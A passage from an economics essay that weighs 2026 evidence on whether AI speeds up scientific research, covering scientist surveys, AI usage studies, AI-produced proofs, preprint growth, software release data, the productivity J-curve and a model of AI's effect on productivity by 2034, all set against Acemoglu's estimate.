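Stated as an annual growth rate, their baseline is much closer to Acemoglu's estimate than to GATE's, but it is still far above Acemoglu's. Growth of 4 to 5 percent a year instead of 2 percent would make GDP 21 to 34 percent higher after a decade, while Acemoglu's largest figure for the GDP gain is 1.56 percent. Faster discovery could account for part of this difference, but a difference this large could also arise without it. If the 32 percent gain in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario arrived over ten years instead of by 2030, growth would average about 4.9 percent a year, and nearly all of the increase would come from AI doing existing work and from the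 investment that follows. Acemoglu's estimate could therefore be more than ten times too low even if he were right to leave out science.

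## What the evidence shows about faster research and measured productivity

Acemoglu left out science because he thought large advances were unlikely within ten years. More than two and a half of those years have passed, and researchers have begun to measure how AI affects their own work. For AI to raise TFP through research, it has to save scientists time, and they have to use that time to produce more results. Some of those results must be useful outside science, and firms have to use them in production. There is plenty of evidence on whether AI saves scientists time, but less on each later step.

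### Time saved

For *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. Nearly half used AI every day. Reported time savings averaged almost seven hours a week, and scientists put most of that time back into research. The average covers only scientists who reported a net saving, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), so the figure for all scientists must be lower.

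A scientist who finishes 45 hours of work in 38 and spends the other seven on more of the same work gets 18 percent more done. But experiments may not speed up. In the earlier example of a laboratory that splits its budget evenly between analysis and experiments, 18 percent more analysis raises total research by about 8 percent. If research stayed that much higher for ten years, the idea production function implies that TFP would rise by about 0.6 percent, nearly as much as Acemoglu's whole estimate.

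That calculation assumes that the reported hours are accurate and apply to every researcher. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) points out that the survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have over-represented frequent AI users. People also misjudge how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 randomised trial by Becker and colleagues, AI coding tools made experienced developers 19 percent slower, though the developers believed they had worked faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust self-reported savings.

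Among scientists who save time with AI, 46 percent spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. If the seven hours saved do not already account for this checking, losing a quarter of them would reduce the laboratory's gain from 8 to about 6 percent.

About 41 percent of the scientists surveyed said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Some 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. An untested hypothesis adds nothing to productivity, though a longer list could help a laboratory choose better experiments. Codreanu and colleagues find that scientists report more insights from other fields, which suggests better choices, but they also find a shift towards safer questions, which suggests worse ones.

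### Which research tasks AI helps with

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), by Johannes Hermle, Benjamin Jones, Lukas Althoff and colleagues, analyses 207,049 research sessions from August and September 2026. The table compares scientists' use of Claude for four kinds of work with the share of research time they spend on each.

| Activity | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
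|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing data | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Gathering data | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Forming ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Anthropic also surveyed 528 scientists, who ranked forming ideas as the most important activity for research results and gathering data as the second. These two activities make up a smaller share of scientists' Claude use than of their working time. Gathering data often requires physical work. Scientists may also generate ideas in sessions that Anthropic counted under other tasks, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) explains.

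An AI classifier sorted the sessions. According to a Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), the classifier identified the right field in 83 percent of artificial transcripts with known answers and the right task in 69 percent. Results for broad categories, according to the same summary, hardly change when Anthropic keeps only the sessions the classifier was confident about.

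According to the report, seven saved hours could also matter more than the laboratory example implies. Researchers spend an estimated 63 percent of their time on duties other than research, such as teaching and reviewing. If AI cut those duties by seven hours in a 45-hour week, and researchers spent all seven on research, their research time would rise by over 40 percent. However, this applies mainly to universities, and businesses perform about three quarters of American research.

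Use of Claude Code for research varies widely between fields. People who work on AI and machine learning make up 1.2 percent of the world's researchers but account for 15.2 percent of research sessions on Claude Code. If these sessions save time, they do so in the field where faster research could in turn improve AI.

OpenAI's data show a similar pattern. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use. Scientists often asked ChatGPT to suggest research directions, but they usually supplied the specific question themselves. After about a third of requests, they followed up on what the AI had produced. In the study's survey, 98 percent of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. All the scientists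 had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so they were probably more optimistic than most.

### Proofs

AI's clearest scientific successes are in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points, The Decoder reported. In September, about 10,000 of the company's AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours by proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. In October, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long some logic problems take to solve. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation*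 (2026) describes the result. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

OpenAI also posted 722 manuscripts in October, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. *AI-assisted science* (Reece, 2026) quotes OpenAI calling the manuscripts "a form of raw research data". The company asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

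A result can be very important to mathematicians and have almost no economic value. In October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a proof, first produced by an Anthropic model, that overturned two standard assumptions in computer science. One was that the number of steps needed to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero must grow roughly as the square of the list's length. The new method reduces the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. For a list of a billion numbers, that saves less than 2 percent of the steps, even ignoring the method's overhead.

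AI can also do theoretical work that is more routine. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers gave groups of AI agents a topic or a whole field and told them to make progress. Much of the output looked like the incremental advances that make up most of a scientist's work. The researchers conclude that AI can already automate a large part of ordinary theoretical research in areas like theirs, but they have not reviewed enough of the output to know how much of it is correct.

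Someone still has to judge whether correct results matter. In *Claude-shaped science*, the physicist Schwartz (2026) describes how Claude connected his calculations with problems in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. The connections were often right but "scientifically unremarkable at first", so he worked with specialists to find questions that mattered in those fields.

### Papers

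The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, roughly twice as many as two years earlier. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv announced a limit of two papers a month for each submitter and said that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education.

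Individual researchers who use AI also appear to publish more. Kusumegi and colleagues studied 2.1 million preprints and found increases of 24 to 89 percent, depending on the field and the author's background. The largest increases were in the social sciences and humanities and among authors whose first language is not English, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026). This pattern suggests much of the gain comes from faster writing.

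The size of the effect is in doubt. *AI and the research assistant* (2026) cites a later paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* whose title refers to "outcome-triggered treatment timing". If a study dates a researcher's adoption of AI from their first paper that shows signs of AI writing, the recorded adoption date always falls when they have just finished a paper, so their output can seem to jump then even if AI made no difference.

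*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares scientists who use AI with those who don't. Scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers but concentrate on fewer topics, according to Tech Times' *AI Tools Boost Scientists' Output but Narrow Their Focus, Nature Study Finds* (2026). Productive scientists may be more likely to adopt new tools, so AI probably did not cause the whole difference.

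A doubling of papers is weak evidence that effective research has doubled, because more papers do not necessarily mean more useful ideas. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that publications have multiplied over the past century while measures of breakthrough work have flattened, and that AI is likely to widen this gap. In a 2025 survey cited by Issues in Science and Technology (2026), 58 percent of researchers worldwide used AI in their work, up from 37 percent a year earlier, but only 22 percent of American respondents thought it would improve the quality of their work.

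### From writing code to releasing software

Software development shows more clearly how gains shrink on the way to a finished product, because developers leave records of each step. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compares developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from software that completes lines of code to agents that work alone.

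| Stage of work | Output multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues find that commits, their measure of coding activity, rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. They attribute the difference to steps that still need people, such as reviewing code and deciding when a product is ready. Their results imply an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort.

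That is lower than the 0.5 in the laboratory example. With an elasticity of 0.25, free AI analysis would increase the laboratory's research by at most 26 percent if it ran the same experiments as before, and by a factor of at most 2.5 if it spent the savings on more experiments. At 0.5, the limits were factors of 2 and 4. Software development differs from scientific research, but much industrial research consists of writing and testing software.

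Demirer and colleagues also examined four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. A smaller share of new apps now reaches even a modest audience. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them, and the data don't show which. The study omits software that companies write for their own use, including the programs research laboratories use.

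### Scenarios for research output

The Anthropic report includes a model of how much AI could increase research if scientists adopted it widely. Press coverage sometimes discusses it with work by the economist Alex Imas, but EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) attributes the scenarios to Jones and his co-authors. Imas and his colleagues argue separately that AI could change the economy abruptly once agents coordinate well enough inside firms.

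In the first scenario, scientists everywhere use current AI. In the second, AI does all the non-physical work. The research budget stays the same in both, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026). The last column applies the equation behind the earlier sensitivity table, assuming all research increases by the same factor, immediately and for ten years.

| Scenario and field | Research output multiplied by | TFP gain after 10 years if all research grew this much |
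|---|---|---|
| Current AI, chemistry | 1.41 | 3% |
| Current AI, computer science | 1.96 | 7% |
| Current AI, statistics | 2.02 | 7% |
| All non-physical work, laboratory sciences | 3–4 | 13–17% |
| All non-physical work, computer science and statistics | 15–16 | 47–49% |

For the whole economy, the bottom row is only a mathematical limit, because most research includes physical work. Scientists in laboratory fields spend about 40 percent of their time on it. If AI did the other 60 percent at no cost and laboratories spent the savings on experiments, research output would rise by a factor of 3.4 at an elasticity of 0.25. That increase is within the report's range for those fields.

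These figures are scenarios that depend on their assumptions, not forecasts. The model does not fully account for the cost of equipment and materials, or for the quality of hypotheses. Even the lower scenario assumes much wider use of AI than today. About 40 percent of the surveyed scientists expect AI to carry out whole research projects on its own by 2030, and about 64 percent by 2035. But most respondents work in the life and health sciences and already use AI actively, so their views may not represent scientists in general.

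### Useful ideas and a disowned study

Growth economists need measurements of AI's effect all the way from the laboratory to new products, but few researchers have made them. A 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, appeared to provide them, but in May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings and asked for its withdrawal. The paper described a company that gave an AI tool to more than a thousand materials scientists, and reported 44 percent more discoveries of new materials, 39 percent more patent applications and 17 percent more product innovation.

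*A new golden age of discovery* (2024), a Google DeepMind report on AI and science, had already linked to the study. The forecasts by Acemoglu and by Aghion and Bunel appeared before the study and do not depend on it. The newer studies described above do not replace it because they measure only time savings, papers, proofs or software.

Outside theoretical fields, scientists still have to test AI's suggestions in the physical world. Biologists have to make a predicted protein and test it in a living system, whereas mathematicians can check a proof against formal rules. Hall reports that AI has not accelerated drug discovery or experimental biology nearly as much as it has mathematics. The Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall that laboratories can automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder.

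Funding and recruitment also take time. Blekhman notes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that a successful grant application in biomedicine takes 12 to 18 months and finding participants for a clinical study takes years. AI can help write the application, but the scientist still has to wait for the decision.

### The delay before ideas raise productivity

The economist James Adams estimated in 1990 that academic research takes roughly twenty years to affect productivity in industry. The delay can be much shorter or longer for other kinds of research. An AI company can offer customers a better model within months, while a new theory in physics may have no commercial use for decades.

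Firms also need time to change how they work, which causes the J-curve that Acemoglu mentions. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain it in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose a company with 100 employees sells $100 million of goods a year. For one year, four employees stop making goods and redesign the company's procedures around AI. Sales fall to $96 million while the number of employees stays the same, so measured productivity drops by 4 percent. The redesign is an investment, like a new machine, but statisticians do not count it as output.

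The next year, everyone returns to production and the new procedures raise sales to $106 million. Measured productivity rises by 10 percent, although the company is only 6 percent more productive than before the redesign. Official statistics therefore understate productivity while companies reorganise and overstate its growth afterwards. For computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate that the true level of TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figure.

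American statisticians already count research spending as investment, so a research boom would not depress measured productivity in the way the J-curve describes. But a laboratory that retrains its staff or redesigns its experiments around AI may show a similar dip. The J-curve also makes weak productivity figures hard to interpret, because we would expect them both from companies preparing for large gains and from companies that will never get them.

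### Productivity statistics so far

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small so far. American productivity has grown faster in recent years, but the paper attributes most of the change to factors that predate generative AI. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Carollo and colleagues still consider large and lasting productivity gains likely, and they think AI already speeds up research and development.

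They completed most of their analysis in June 2026, and later data show no obvious acceleration. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in businesses outside farming was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That was at the low end of the range for the past two years. According to EconoTimes, the economist Jason Furman sees early signs that AI has slightly raised the economy's capacity to produce, but he considers the evidence debatable. He is more confident that spending on data centres and rising share prices have increased demand. Spending on data centres raises GDP as soon as construction begins, even if AI never makes anyone more productive.

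An effect larger than the task formula implies would still be hard to detect in aggregate statistics. The formula implies a gain of 0.25 to 0.4 percent for mid-2026, or about a tenth of a percentage point a year over three years, while TFP growth often changes by a full percentage point from one year to the next.

The effect of faster research would be even harder to see. If AI had raised all research by 8 percent since the beginning of 2024, and discoveries reached production at once, TFP would now be only about 0.2 percent higher. With a three-year delay, almost none of that gain would have arrived yet. The Federal Reserve's findings are therefore useful evidence that AI has not yet transformed ordinary work, but they are almost no help in judging whether it is accelerating research.

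### Acemoglu's premise about science

The large advances that Acemoglu considered unlikely have already happened in mathematics and theoretical computer science. AI has solved famous problems in these fields, and agents can now do much of the routine work, which is changing how people do research. Acemoglu's judgement has held up better for experimental science. AI gives experimental researchers useful predictions and saves them time, but the evidence does not yet show that it has generally sped up the development of new medicines or materials.

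Whether AI-driven advances can affect GDP by 2034 depends on the kind of research. The 2026 proofs probably cannot add much by then, but faster development work could.

Suppose AI raises all research above its normal path at the start of 2027 and keeps it there. With Jones and Summers' delays of three years for development, six for applied research and twenty for basic research, production benefits by the end of 2034 from five years of additional development, two years of additional applied research and no additional basic research. Weighting these by their shares of spending, the earlier equation becomes

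TFP gain, in logarithms = 0.6 × (1/2.86) × ln(1 + 0.16 × increase in research)

In the version without delays, the corresponding number was 0.38 for a full ten years of research. The 0.16 is smaller because of both the delays and the later start.

| Increase in research from 2027 | TFP gain by the end of 2034 |
|---|---|
| 8% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 0.7% |
| 41% | 1.3% |
| 100% | 3.1% |
| 250% | 7.3% |

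An increase of about 20 percent would thus add as much to TFP by 2034 as all the task savings in Acemoglu's estimate. The 8 percent from the laboratory example is less than that, and the 41 percent in Anthropic's scenario for chemistry with current AI is about twice as much. If research causes only half of TFP growth, the gains are about half as large, so matching Acemoglu's estimate would require an increase of about 40 percent.

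Software could benefit sooner than the table implies, since companies can distribute it without building factories or waiting for clinical trials. AI researchers are also among the heaviest users of AI in their work. If they produce better models faster, other firms could use those models well before 2034. However, developers on the app marketplaces released more software without any increase in its total use, so faster development may not bring a matching benefit.
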